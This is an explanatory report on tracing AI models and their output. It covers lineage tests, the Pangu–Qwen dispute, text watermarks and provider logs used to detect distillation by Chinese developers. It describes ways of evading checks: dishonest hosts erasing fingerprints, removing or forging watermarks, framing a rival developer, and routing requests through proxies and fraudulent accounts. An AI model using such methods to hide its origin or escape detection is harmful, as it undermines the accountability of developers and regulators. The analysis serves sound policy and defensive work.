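Many companies let customers use a model without giving them its weights. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that works without them. An investigator sends the same random prompts to the suspect model and its possible source, and counts how often both continue with the same word. Because any two models sometimes agree, the investigator also compares the suspect with control models, which do similar work but are not its source.

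If the suspect agrees with the possible source on 450 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 300, the gap is so large that it would almost never arise by chance. With 320 and 300, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 17% of the time, and the investigator should draw no conclusion. The possible source counts as a match only if the suspect agrees with it more often than with any control, and the more controls there are, the stronger the statistical evidence must be.

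In trials with more than 600 models, this test found 80 to 90% of the true relationships, and 90 to 95% of its matches were correct. Some errors had causes other than chance in the choice of prompts. Two medical models may agree unusually often because their developers used similar data. Badly chosen controls can also make ordinary agreement look suspicious, such as when a suspect coding model is compared with general models.

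*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions instead. Its fingerprint is a set of forty questions. On each one, the source model chooses the same wrong option by a wide margin, whatever order the options appear in, and unrelated models seldom choose that option. Scholars trace the ancestry of manuscripts in a similar way, through the errors that copyists passed on.

Zhang and colleagues tested 770 pairs from 56 models, including fine-tuned, merged, compressed and distilled versions. At a false-match rate of 1%, Stemma found 88% of the related pairs and the test by Nikolić and colleagues found 19%. Much of the difference came from the templates that chat models use to format prompts, which changed the wording that the older tests compared. When every model received plain prompts, the best older test found 82% and Stemma found 90%.

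| Test | Access to the suspect model | Models tested | Related pairs found | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, exact versions | Its weights | 21 | All 69 | Whatever rate the examiner chooses |
| Nikolić and colleagues | Its answers | More than 600 | 80–90% | 5–10% of all matches |
| Stemma | Its answers | 56 | 88% | 1% of unrelated pairs |

About 7% of Stemma's matches were wrong, which is comparable to the 5 to 10% above. Its 1% figure is the share of unrelated pairs that it wrongly matched. Of the 770 pairs, 98 were related and 672 were not, and Stemma produced 86 true matches and about 7 false ones.

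### How false matches build up

A p-value is the chance that two unrelated models would match at least as closely as the tested pair. People often mistake it for the chance that the tested models are unrelated, which also depends on how likely a relationship seemed before the test.

Suppose investigators already think, based on other evidence, that there is a 50% chance that a company built its model from a particular source. A Stemma match would raise that to 99%. Now suppose they have no particular source in mind and compare the model with 2,000 candidates, one of which is the true source. They should expect about 20 false matches and will probably find the true one as well, so each match has only about a 4% chance of being right. Police face the same problem when they search a large DNA database without a suspect.

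The usual remedy is to require stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. To keep the chance of any false match to at most 5% over 2,000 comparisons, each match needs a p-value of at most 1 in 40,000. The faster weight test can easily meet that standard, but the simple version would need 39,999 shuffles instead of 99. Nobody can tell whether Stemma meets it, because 672 unrelated pairs are far too few to measure such a rare error.

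Even a few tests can produce a misleading result. Zhu and colleagues trained two models on the same data from different random weights and compared them with four tests at four stages of training. One of the 16 p-values was 2.7%, below the usual 5% threshold for significance, although the models were unrelated. Chance alone would produce about one result below that threshold in 16.

A true match may also involve no wrongdoing. Thousands of people modify open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and the models' licences often allow it. Zhang and colleagues warn against using Stemma's scores as the sole basis for enforcement and suggest checking them against licences and development records.

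### What modification can erase

Ordinary modification weakens some fingerprints much more than others. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose, clearly lowered two older measures of weight similarity on some models. The paper's own measure, based on how a model processes its input, stayed close to its maximum. A model can also still be traced after pruning, which removes parts of it to make it smaller. Ruichong Zhang's test linked Meta's Llama 3.2-1B to the much larger model it was pruned from, even though Meta had trained it further afterwards. *AWM* proposes another way to compare weights, designed to survive pruning, long retraining and other heavy changes.

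Planted fingerprints have a more uneven record. In *KinGuard* (2026), two rounds of fine-tuning completely erased one older scheme and made another unreliable. Merging, which combines the weights of two models, quickly erased both. The paper's own fingerprint, which teaches the model a body of knowledge instead of isolated prompts and answers, survived merging almost every time. In *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025), one older scheme failed on all three models tested after fine-tuning on French conversations, and another failed on two, while the paper's new scheme worked on all three. Most of the fingerprints in *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) survived fine-tuning, and most survived when the weights were stored at lower precision.

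The inventors of the new schemes produced these results using tests they chose themselves, and older schemes had also appeared robust when their own inventors tested them. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) acted as a dishonest host who runs someone else's model and wants to hide its origin. They completely defeated ten recent schemes while keeping the models useful.

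The accuracy figures for Stemma and the test by Nikolić and colleagues also apply only when nobody is trying to evade the tests, as when someone copies a model carelessly or sees no need to hide it. The tests still have some deterrent value, because disguising a copy takes skill and effort, and a start-up that copies a model to save money may not bother. A well-funded developer that is breaking the law has much more reason to disguise its copy.

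A failed match can therefore protect a guilty developer, just as clean chip records can. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that a company made a forbidden model from a particular source. If violators never try to disguise their models, finding no match with Stemma should lower that estimate to 11%. If half of them disguise their models successfully, it should lower the estimate only to 36%. A regulator that relied on the published detection rate would clear the company too readily.

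### The dispute over Pangu

On 30 June 2025 the Chinese company Huawei published Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion weights. Four days later a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of making it from Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model from another Chinese company, Alibaba. The group said Huawei had enlarged Qwen and trained it further, a process called upcycling, and then claimed to have trained a new model from scratch.

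The group's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), examined four sets of weights in each layer that control how the model relates the words in a text to one another. It measured how widely each set's weights were spread around their average. Plotting this spread from the first layer to the last gives four curves for each model. Pangu's curves had an average correlation of 0.927 with Qwen's, where 1 would be a perfect match. Most other pairs among the paper's 12 models had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. The curves also matched closely for some models with a documented common origin, including one that Alibaba had made by upcycling.

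Other evidence also supported the accusation. Huawei's published code contained a 2024 copyright notice naming the Qwen team, as zhangxinyue (2025) reported for the news site TMTPost. HonestAGI later added that both models used a type of weight that most open models had abandoned, in a nearly identical pattern. *LLM-Fingerprint*, a copy of the group's project page posted by sweetsky123, mentions messages from people who claimed to work on Pangu and confirmed the accusation, though the group admitted that it could not verify who they were.

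Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on 5 July, saying that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen*, 2025). The lab also said that it had used other groups' open-source code in line with the relevant standards (Yicai Global, *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*). That is a reasonable explanation for the copyright notice, since a company can reuse Alibaba's code without reusing its weights.

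HonestAGI's statistical test was open to serious criticism. It reduces the millions of weights in a layer to four numbers and has no known rate of false matches. Models with similar designs and training might develop similar curves independently. Pairs within the Qwen family scored as high as 0.9, which Yoon and colleagues treated as ordinary variation among one company's models. A score of 0.927 was therefore less exceptional than it first appeared. HonestAGI conceded that one or two of the four curves could match by coincidence, but argued that Pangu matched in too many places. The paper also gave Pangu's training data as 13 trillion tokens in one passage and 15 trillion in another. The analysis soon disappeared from GitHub, where the group had posted it, though The Decoder noted that an archived copy remained.

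Much stronger evidence came in August from Ruichong Zhang, a researcher at Tsinghua University. A language model stores a long list of numbers for every token, and the random starting weights determine what each position in the list comes to represent. Position 12 in one model therefore has no particular connection with any single position in an unrelated model. Zhang compared the lists for 101,486 tokens that Pangu and Qwen shared and found that the positions corresponded almost one to one. Other parts of the two models also matched.

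Zhang also tested models whose history was known. Two models that started from different random weights did not match, even when trained on the same data. By contrast, a rival method based on the models' internal activity showed a strong similarity between the early layers of unrelated Llama and Qwen models.

The p-value for Pangu and Qwen was a decimal point followed by more than three million zeros. That figure is not the chance that the result is wrong, because a programming mistake or a mislabelled file is vastly more likely. Zhang also warns that rounding errors could make the true p-value much larger. But even if rounding had doubled the measured match, the corrected p-value would still have about 800,000 zeros, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the match.

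The test cannot show which of two models was derived from the other. Pangu matched Qwen2.5-14B and appeared about nine months later, so Zhang concluded that Huawei had reused Qwen's weights. Two models with a common ancestor would also match, but in that case Huawei's claim to have trained Pangu from scratch would still be false. The dispute produced no agreed verdict, but the evidence from the weights clearly favours the accusation.

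Comparing the models' weights does not show who at Huawei made any decision to build on Alibaba's Qwen, or how many people knew. Yoon and colleagues wrote that the main contributors to Huawei's model were probably aware of misconduct, but the comparison could not establish that. Alibaba had published Qwen for others to build on, so the alleged wrong was mainly that Huawei failed to give credit and misdescribed how it had made its model.

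For an accuser, the advantage of this kind of evidence over secret intelligence is that anyone can download both models and repeat Zhang's test on a personal computer within an hour. Sceptics do not have to wait for a government to release its evidence, as they did after the Sony hack.

### The model and its user

Huawei had put its own name on Pangu, so everyone knew who had released it. If criminals run a fraud with a modified version of Llama, a lineage test may show that the model came from Meta, but Meta released the weights publicly. If 10,000 groups have downloaded them, the match gives investigators no reason to suspect one group more than another. Lin drew a similar distinction for computer intrusions, where finding the machine behind an attack does not identify the person at the keyboard.

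Someone may also have modified the model before the criminals obtained it. One person can remove a model's safety training, another can post the result online and a third can use it in a crime. The weights may contain evidence of the modification but no record of who made it. A close match with an intermediate version could narrow the search, but only if few people had that version.

A government could mistake a model's developer for its user, and attackers could exploit that mistake by choosing a model from a country the victim already distrusts. Even a government that avoided the mistake would gain little deterrence against misuse, because knowing who developed a widely available model doesn't make any particular user more likely to be punished.

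Lineage tests are more useful when the offence concerns the model's origin. They can expose a company that passes off another's model as its own or breaks a licence. They can also link a forbidden release to a developer that had kept the original private. Without the test, the release might go unpunished because nobody could prove its origin. A match points to one developer and helps to clear the others, which is close to the kind of improvement that always strengthens deterrence in the attribution model.

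The developer could still reply that someone had stolen the weights and released them. A law could make developers responsible for guarding their most dangerous models, so a regulator would not have to prove who leaked one. This resembles Shavit's proposal to hold the last owner responsible for a missing chip. A developer that shares a model with a few customers could also plant a different fingerprint in each copy, which would show whose copy had leaked unless the leaker removed the fingerprint.

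These tests all require a related model for comparison. If a developer secretly trained a forbidden model from new random weights and never let investigators see it or any relative of it, a lineage test would have nothing to match. Regulators could ask developers to deposit their models or fingerprints of them, but a developer that hid its chips would presumably hide its model too.

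## Watermarks in AI output

Testing a model's lineage requires access to the model, but investigators often have only something it produced, such as a fake news article or a batch of fraudulent emails. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a model's operator places in the output so that a detector can find it. It appears in the model's ordinary answers, unlike a planted fingerprint, which appears only in response to a secret prompt.

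### Counting green words

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible token a probability and then draws one at random. Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, showed how to hide a mark in these draws. As *BiMark* (2025) and *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) describe the scheme, it works as follows:

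1. A secret key and the preceding tokens split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The split looks random to anyone without the key. The green list contains a share γ of all tokens.
2. The operator's software makes every green token somewhat more likely, and the model draws as usual.
3. The next token gets a new split, and the process repeats.
4. Later, someone with the key recreates each split and counts the green tokens in a text.

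The author of an unmarked text knew nothing about the key, so about a share γ of its tokens should be green. The detector measures the excess:

z = (G − γT) ÷ √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here G is the number of green tokens and T is the total. Suppose a text has 200 words, each word is one token, and half the vocabulary is green. An unmarked text should have about 100 green words, give or take 7. If the detector counts 130, *z* is 4.2, and an unmarked text would reach that count about once in 75,000 times.

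Even at this threshold, a detector would wrongly flag about 130 of every 10 million human-written essays. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) reports that OpenAI raised this problem in 2024, when it explained why it had built a text watermark but not released it.

Longer texts give much better evidence. If 65% of the words are green, *z* is 2.1 for 50 words and 8.5 for 800. The evidence is weaker when the model has few plausible words to choose from. If it has a real choice for only one word in five, as it might when writing code, a 200-word text would have about 106 green words, and about a fifth of unmarked texts that long have at least as many.

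### Google's tournament

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text has marked text in Gemini's consumer products since 2024. It changes how the model draws each token without making any group of tokens more likely overall. In a simplified version with one round, the model draws two candidates using its normal probabilities. Each candidate gets a score of 0 or 1 based on a watermarking key and the preceding tokens. The model picks the candidate with the higher score, or picks at random if they tie. The full version is a tournament with many rounds, 30 by default according to *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025).

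The detector recalculates the scores and averages them. Unmarked text averages 0.5. When the two candidates are different words, at least one scores 1 three times out of four, so the winner averages 0.75. When both draws produce the same word, there is no choice to make, so the average stays at 0.5. The one-round average is therefore 0.625 when two words are equally likely, but only 0.52 when one word has a 95% probability.

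Google compared users' ratings of nearly 20 million Gemini responses, with and without the watermark, and found no difference in quality. Nemecek and colleagues tested the open-source version on two open-weight models. On prose, the watermark changed quality no more than a different random seed did. On code, it lowered one model's correctness by three percentage points, and the detector still did little better than chance. *TextSeal* (2026) found that Google's more elaborate detector became much less accurate on kinds of text it had not been trained on, and used a simple *z*-score instead.

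### Who has to mark output

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark their output so that machines can detect it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. That grace period is over, and violators face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

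A voluntary code explains how to comply using signed metadata and invisible watermarks, and requires signatories to offer detectors. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the providers' section. The European Commission's list of signatories does not include xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba, though providers may comply in other ways.

China's labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025 and require both visible labels and hidden labels in file metadata. California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text. A 2025 amendment delayed the Act's start from January to August 2026.

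Anthropic began marking text from new Claude models in August. By early December, its list of marked models went back as far as Claude Opus 3, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. For six older models, the mark may be unreliable if a customer changes the token sampling settings. Regulators, police, journalists and researchers can apply to use the detector, but the public cannot yet. Restricting access makes the mark harder to remove, since anyone with a free detector could keep editing a text until the mark disappeared.

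In September, Nemecek and colleagues found that no provider had published its detector's error rates, so outsiders don't know how often the detectors are right. Error rates from laboratory tests are a poor substitute because they depend on the strength of the watermark and the kind of text.

Google and OpenAI put SynthID watermarks in the images their models generate, according to Simons (2026) in *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text*. Claude instead attaches a signed note to a file's metadata. The signature makes the note hard to fake, but a screenshot of the file doesn't include it.

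### Traces in a model trained on marked text

A watermark can also show that someone trained a new model on another model's output. Comparing the two models' weights cannot reveal this. A model learns to predict the next token in its training data, so if green tokens are slightly too common there, the new model learns to slightly prefer them. Researchers call such a model "radioactive".

To test for this, an investigator feeds marked text to the suspect model and counts how often the model's most likely next token is green. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) warns that the model may just be copying green tokens from earlier in the passage, so the investigator has to allow for repetition.

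The traces are usually faint, but the investigator can collect many predictions. Suppose half the vocabulary is green and the suspect model predicts a green token 52% of the time. Over 1,000 predictions, an innocent model would reach 52% or more about one time in ten. Over 20,000, the chance falls to about one in 130 million.

*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) found clear traces in models fine-tuned on marked text, whereas training on unmarked text was hard to detect in the most realistic cases. The trace is stronger when marked text makes up more of the training data and when the model memorises more of it, according to *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025). For one small Llama model and SynthID-Text, *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* reports p-values ranging from about 10⁻⁶³ (overwhelming evidence)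 to 0.38 (no evidence), depending on the conditions.

These p-values can also mislead, because the calculation assumes that an innocent model chooses green tokens at the normal rate. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking* shows that this holds only if the watermark acted on each token separately. Otherwise, an innocent model that writes much like the marked one will choose green tokens more often than that.

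Even a genuine trace shows only that a model learned from watermarked text. People post Claude's and Gemini's answers online, so a developer that collects web pages will pick some up without ever using either model. A strong trace is therefore better evidence of deliberate copying than a weak one, but investigators would need to know how strong a trace ordinary web data leaves.

### Removing the mark

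If each split depends on the word before, replacing a word also changes the split for the next one, so editing weakens the mark by more than the share of words replaced. In the 200-word example, replacing one word in five at random would disturb 36% of the positions. The expected number of green words would fall from 130 to about 119, a count that about one in 230 unmarked texts would reach. If the operator used one fixed split, the count would fall only to 124, but a fixed split is easier for an outsider to work out.

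According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), rewriting every word removes the mark, but some of it should survive light editing. Research on similar watermarks supports both points and shows that paraphrasing and translation weaken the marks considerably. *Watermarking* (Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri, 2026) goes further and describes strong watermarking as impossible against someone who adapts to it. Not every removal tool works, though. Within a week of Anthropic's announcement, more than 10,000 people had bookmarked one on GitHub whose makers had published no evidence that it worked.

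People who run an open-weight model can avoid the watermark by using different software, because the watermark is part of the software that draws tokens. A developer could instead train the mark into the weights, as the first draft of the EU code suggested in December 2025. The final version only encourages developers to mark output at the model level, according to Slaughter and May. Even a mark in the weights might be lost if a user trained the model further.

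### What a missing mark suggests

A missing watermark can protect a guilty developer, just as clean chip records can. It can also direct suspicion towards a developer that never promised to mark its output.

Suppose a government finds a piece of foreign propaganda and has three equally likely suspects, developers A, B and C. A and B watermark their output, and the watermark survives 80% of the time. C doesn't use one. If the propaganda has no watermark, the probability that C made it rises from 33% to 71%, while the probability for A and B falls to 14% each. But if A switched off its watermark for this job, it has protected itself and made C look guilty.

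If a government thought A and B would each switch off the watermark half the time when doing something forbidden, its suspicion of C would be only 45%. With a retaliation threshold of 60%, it would punish nobody. A government that overlooked this possibility would punish C, and A would escape punishment either way.

The obvious remedy is to check that A's watermark is on, but that is difficult without the key. Desyatirikov (2026) tried it on Claude in *Watermark Claims Under Test*. In the test, a model copies a sentence that ends in a string of digits and then adds one of four words. A watermark should make some of those words more likely than others, depending on the digits. Ten versions of the test found no such effect in Claude Fable 5.1, although Anthropic says the model's output carries a watermark.

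One possible reason is that SynthID-Text doesn't watermark a token choice if the same preceding tokens have already appeared. If Claude's version also counts tokens in the user's prompt, quoting the digits there turns off the watermark in the text being tested. Desyatirikov therefore put spaces between the digits and asked the model to write them without spaces.

| Model | Watermark | How much the choice of word varied with the digits |
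|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, September | Yes | 57 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5, September | No | 12 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5, November | Yes | 47 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, September | No | 7 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, November | Yes | 13 points |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 59 points |

The change in Sonnet 5 is the best evidence of a watermark, because it appeared after Anthropic listed the model as marked, and the pattern closely resembled Fable's. But Haiku 4.5 hardly changed, and an unmarked Qwen model varied as much as Fable. Fable also refused many of the prompts, more often for some digits than for others. Desyatirikov considers a watermark the most plausible explanation but left the planned verdict on Fable inconclusive.

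Outsiders can struggle to detect a watermark even when the provider says it is there, so a negative result is weak evidence that the provider switched it off. A regulator would do better to inspect the provider's software or run the official detector on newly generated output, though neither check would rule out a separate copy of the model without the watermark.

### Framing an innocent developer

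An attacker may also add a watermark to text the model didn't produce. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) describes "watermark stealing", in which attackers study enough of a model's output to work out which words some watermarks favour, then remove or imitate the mark. Keeping the list of favoured words (the "green list") fixed helps a watermark survive editing but makes the list easier to work out, so a watermark that survives editing well may also be easier to forge.

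An attacker may be able to implicate Anthropic without stealing anything, by writing propaganda with another model, having Claude translate it, and publishing the result. Anthropic says Claude's translations carry the watermark because Claude chooses every word. The watermark would be genuine, but a government that took it as proof that Claude wrote the original would be wrong. The same problem affects honest people who write their own text and ask a model to rework it.

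Forgery makes genuine marks less useful too. Suppose 90 of 100 harmful texts with a provider's mark came from its model. If forgers produced another 50 harmful texts with the same mark, only 60% would be genuine. A regulator that required a 75% probability that a marked text was genuine would stop acting on the mark, even when the provider was responsible.

### A provider, an account or nobody

What a match reveals depends on who holds the key and how many keys there are.

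| Kind of mark | What a match points to |
|---|---|
| One key for all of a provider's output | The provider |
| A different key for each customer | The customer's account |
| A mark that carries a message | Whatever the operator encoded, such as an account number |
| A mark trained into public weights | The model, but nobody in particular who ran it |

Anthropic says its mark cannot identify a person, an organisation or a conversation. SynthID-Text as published carries no identifying information either. *WorldCup Sampling for Multi-bit LLM Watermarking* (2026) classes it as a "zero-bit" scheme, meaning that only the mark's presence can be detected. But Nemecek and colleagues point out that a provider could give each customer a separate key and identify the account by checking which key matched. Only an audit of the keys, not an outside test, could establish whether a provider was doing this.

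Identifying an account also takes more text. With the 65% green rate from the earlier example, a provider checking one key would need about 60 words to keep the risk of a false match to 1%. Checking a million customers' keys would take about 350 words for the same overall risk, because each key adds another chance of a false match. Even then, the account's owner may not be the person who used it.

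A provider that watermarks all its output with a single key can tell that its model was probably involved, but not who was using it. Police who find the watermark in a batch of fraudulent emails learn which company to ask. The watermark will deter the fraudster only if that company can find the account in its records.

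## Usage logs and the accusations of model copying

A usage log is a provider's record of requests to its model. It typically includes the time of each request, the account and internet address it came from, and often the customer's prompt and the model's answer. In 2026 American companies used such logs to accuse Chinese developers of copying their models, and the US government then made its own accusation.

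### How distillation works

The alleged copying is distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a strong "teacher" model and trains its own "student" model on the answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a typical project from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. The teacher can also grade the student's answers, so that training rewards those with high grades.

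Developers routinely use distillation to make cheaper versions of their own models, and it is not illegal. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competing models, and Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. The "attack" in these cases is mainly a breach of the provider's terms, often committed through accounts opened under false pretences.

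Lineage tests cannot detect distillation, but a provider can detect it from usage logs while the copying is still going on.

### From a request to a company

The fullest public account of how a provider detects model copying is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026). In it, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. A single request for expert data analysis looks harmless, but when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations on it, all aimed at the same narrow skill, they look like they are collecting training data.

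That pattern shows what the accounts are for but not who runs them. The table lists the main clues and some ways each could mislead.

| Clue | What it helps to connect | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Many variations on one prompt | Requests to a training project | Researchers testing a model send similar batches |
| Shared payments and synchronised traffic | Accounts to each other | A reseller's customers may share both |
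| Internet addresses and servers | Accounts to a network | A proxy hides the customer's own address |
| Request details that match an employee | Accounts to a person | Someone could copy details from a public profile |
| Activity that fits a company's product plans | Accounts to a company | Rivals often work on similar products at the same time |

Anthropic said that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and coordinated their timing, and that it traced them to specific DeepSeek researchers through request metadata (the technical details attached to each request). In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic attributed another campaign to MiniMax using metadata, infrastructure and the company's public product plans, and caught it before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly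 half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

Several weak clues can add up to a strong case. Suppose five labs are equally likely to be behind a group of accounts, and the timing of the requests is three times as likely if lab A is responsible as if any other lab is. The probability that A is responsible rises from 20% to 43%. If the metadata also matches A's staff, and such a match is 50 times as likely if A is responsible, the probability rises to 97%.

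This calculation assumes that the clues are independent. A competitor that wanted to frame A could copy the details of A's employees and time its requests to fit A's plans, and the two clues together would then be much weaker evidence. Nothing in the public evidence suggests that anyone did this, but a lab would gain if the United States sanctioned its rival by mistake.

Even if a provider traces accounts to a company with certainty, its usage logs are evidence only that the company collected answers, because any training happens on computers the provider cannot see. A watermark could help show that the company trained on those answers if investigators found the watermark's traces in its finished model, but Anthropic began marking Claude's text only in August, after most of the alleged copying.

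### Proxies and resellers

Chinese developers can reach American models through proxies, which pass on customers' requests under other accounts. Anthropic described networks that spread requests across its own service and several cloud platforms, so that a new account replaces each one Anthropic bans. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of ordinary customers.

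US agencies call the grey-market proxies "transfer stations". *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, cautions that the presence of a transfer station does not prove that all its customers are distilling. Some may just want to use Claude where Anthropic doesn't sell it.

A developer can avoid the provider's systems by buying conversations that other people have had with a model. The provider's log would contain only the original customers' requests and might hold no evidence of the buyer. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes this route as harder to stop than direct collection.

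A proxy protects its customers much better against sanctions than against losing access. A provider can close an account knowing only that it is breaking the provider's rules, but a government needs to know which company was behind the account before it can impose sanctions.

### The accusations of 2026

Seetharaman and Arámburo reported for Reuters that OpenAI told a House committee on 12 February that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had used disguised third-party routers to get around its restrictions. OpenAI also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect output automatically. Just Security treats OpenAI's statement as corroborating Anthropic's account, which appeared 11 days later. The two companies had separate logs and reached the same conclusion about DeepSeek, but both compete with DeepSeek.

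In April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In June Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of conducting 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

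On 8 September the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and that distillation was the core of the companies' strategy.

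Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic described its types of evidence and gave a prompt resembling those it had seen, but it published no account records or internet addresses. It said it had shared technical indicators with other labs, cloud providers and the authorities. In the passages on DeepSeek and Moonshot, the agencies list the American models and skills they say each company copied, but they don't explain how they linked the traffic to the company. They also give no public evidence in those passages for their claim about the Chinese government.

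Some details in the advisory are also hard to accept as written. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled several models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but they include Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did not release until September 2025. DeepSeek could have used it for a later model or update, but not in the period given. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for public download, so Moonshot needed no false account to learn from it. These problems don't refute the main accusation, but they are a reason not to take the unexplained parts of the advisory on trust.

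The accused companies' own papers are better public evidence on the narrower question of whether their researchers used distillation. Reuters found that Alibaba researchers had described, in April 2025, using OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models. This confirms that they used distillation, but not whether Alibaba was behind the 25,000 accounts.

Sources also disagree about how much distillation helped. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Usage logs cannot settle the disagreement because they record how much a company collected but can't be used to measure how much worse its model would have been without that material.

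### How the accused replied

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when TechInformed covered Anthropic's February accusation. When American officials raised the subject in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments, according to the US official who spoke to Reuters.

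The day after the September advisory, China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry argued that American companies had distilled Chinese models too, and that Washington was applying a double standard. The ministry promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

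The charge of a double standard has some basis. Hsiao (2026) reported in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers were building products on Chinese open models. But a developer that publishes its weights invites others to build on them, and the American complaint was about false accounts and evasion of access rules. In Xinhua's report, the ministry's spokesperson did not mention the false accounts or the evasion.

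### Blocked accounts and missing sanctions

The most direct penalty was the loss of accounts, which distillers can replace by using proxies. OpenAI's memo suggested that its own blocking had not ended the copying, according to the Taipei Times (2026). The September advisory recommended that providers also subtly change the answers they give suspected distillers, to make the collected data less useful. This is deterrence by denial, and it doesn't require the provider to identify the company. However, innocent customers who send similar requests could also get worse answers, and they might never learn why.

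Sanctions were slower to come. By June an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology. Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that the administration delayed the listings to avoid friction with Beijing. The attribution model leaves out such reasons for delay, and better logs would not have removed them.

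In November the United States tightened its chip controls with a new rule on sales to third-party data centres (Derek Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). A week later the Commerce Department put seven companies in Southeast Asia on the Entity List. Most were affiliates of Megaspeed, the cloud company whose missing chips had drawn investigators' attention, but one was a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba (*U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist*, 2026).

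The rule quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) bases the listings on a significant risk that the companies would divert advanced chips. It does not mention distillation as a reason, and it lists none of the six accused developers themselves.

### Whether the copying fell

Early evidence suggests that accusation alone did not stop the copying. Anthropic attributed more exchanges to Alibaba over about six weeks between April and June than it had attributed in February to the other three companies combined. The agencies also say that Moonshot, which Anthropic had named in February, took significant data from Claude Fable 5, which came out later. The larger number doesn't prove that copying had increased, since Anthropic may have become better at finding such traffic, but it does show that a great deal continued.

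There is less evidence for the months since the September advisory. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. But the papers it describes in detail date from November 2024 to February 2026, so they can't show how companies reacted to the advisory.

The wider American crackdown appeared to be starting to hurt Chinese developers. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reported in November that both the US government and American AI companies were clamping down on methods these developers had long relied on. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. That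 forecast is about access to chips, so it provides little evidence on whether the accusations deterred distillation.

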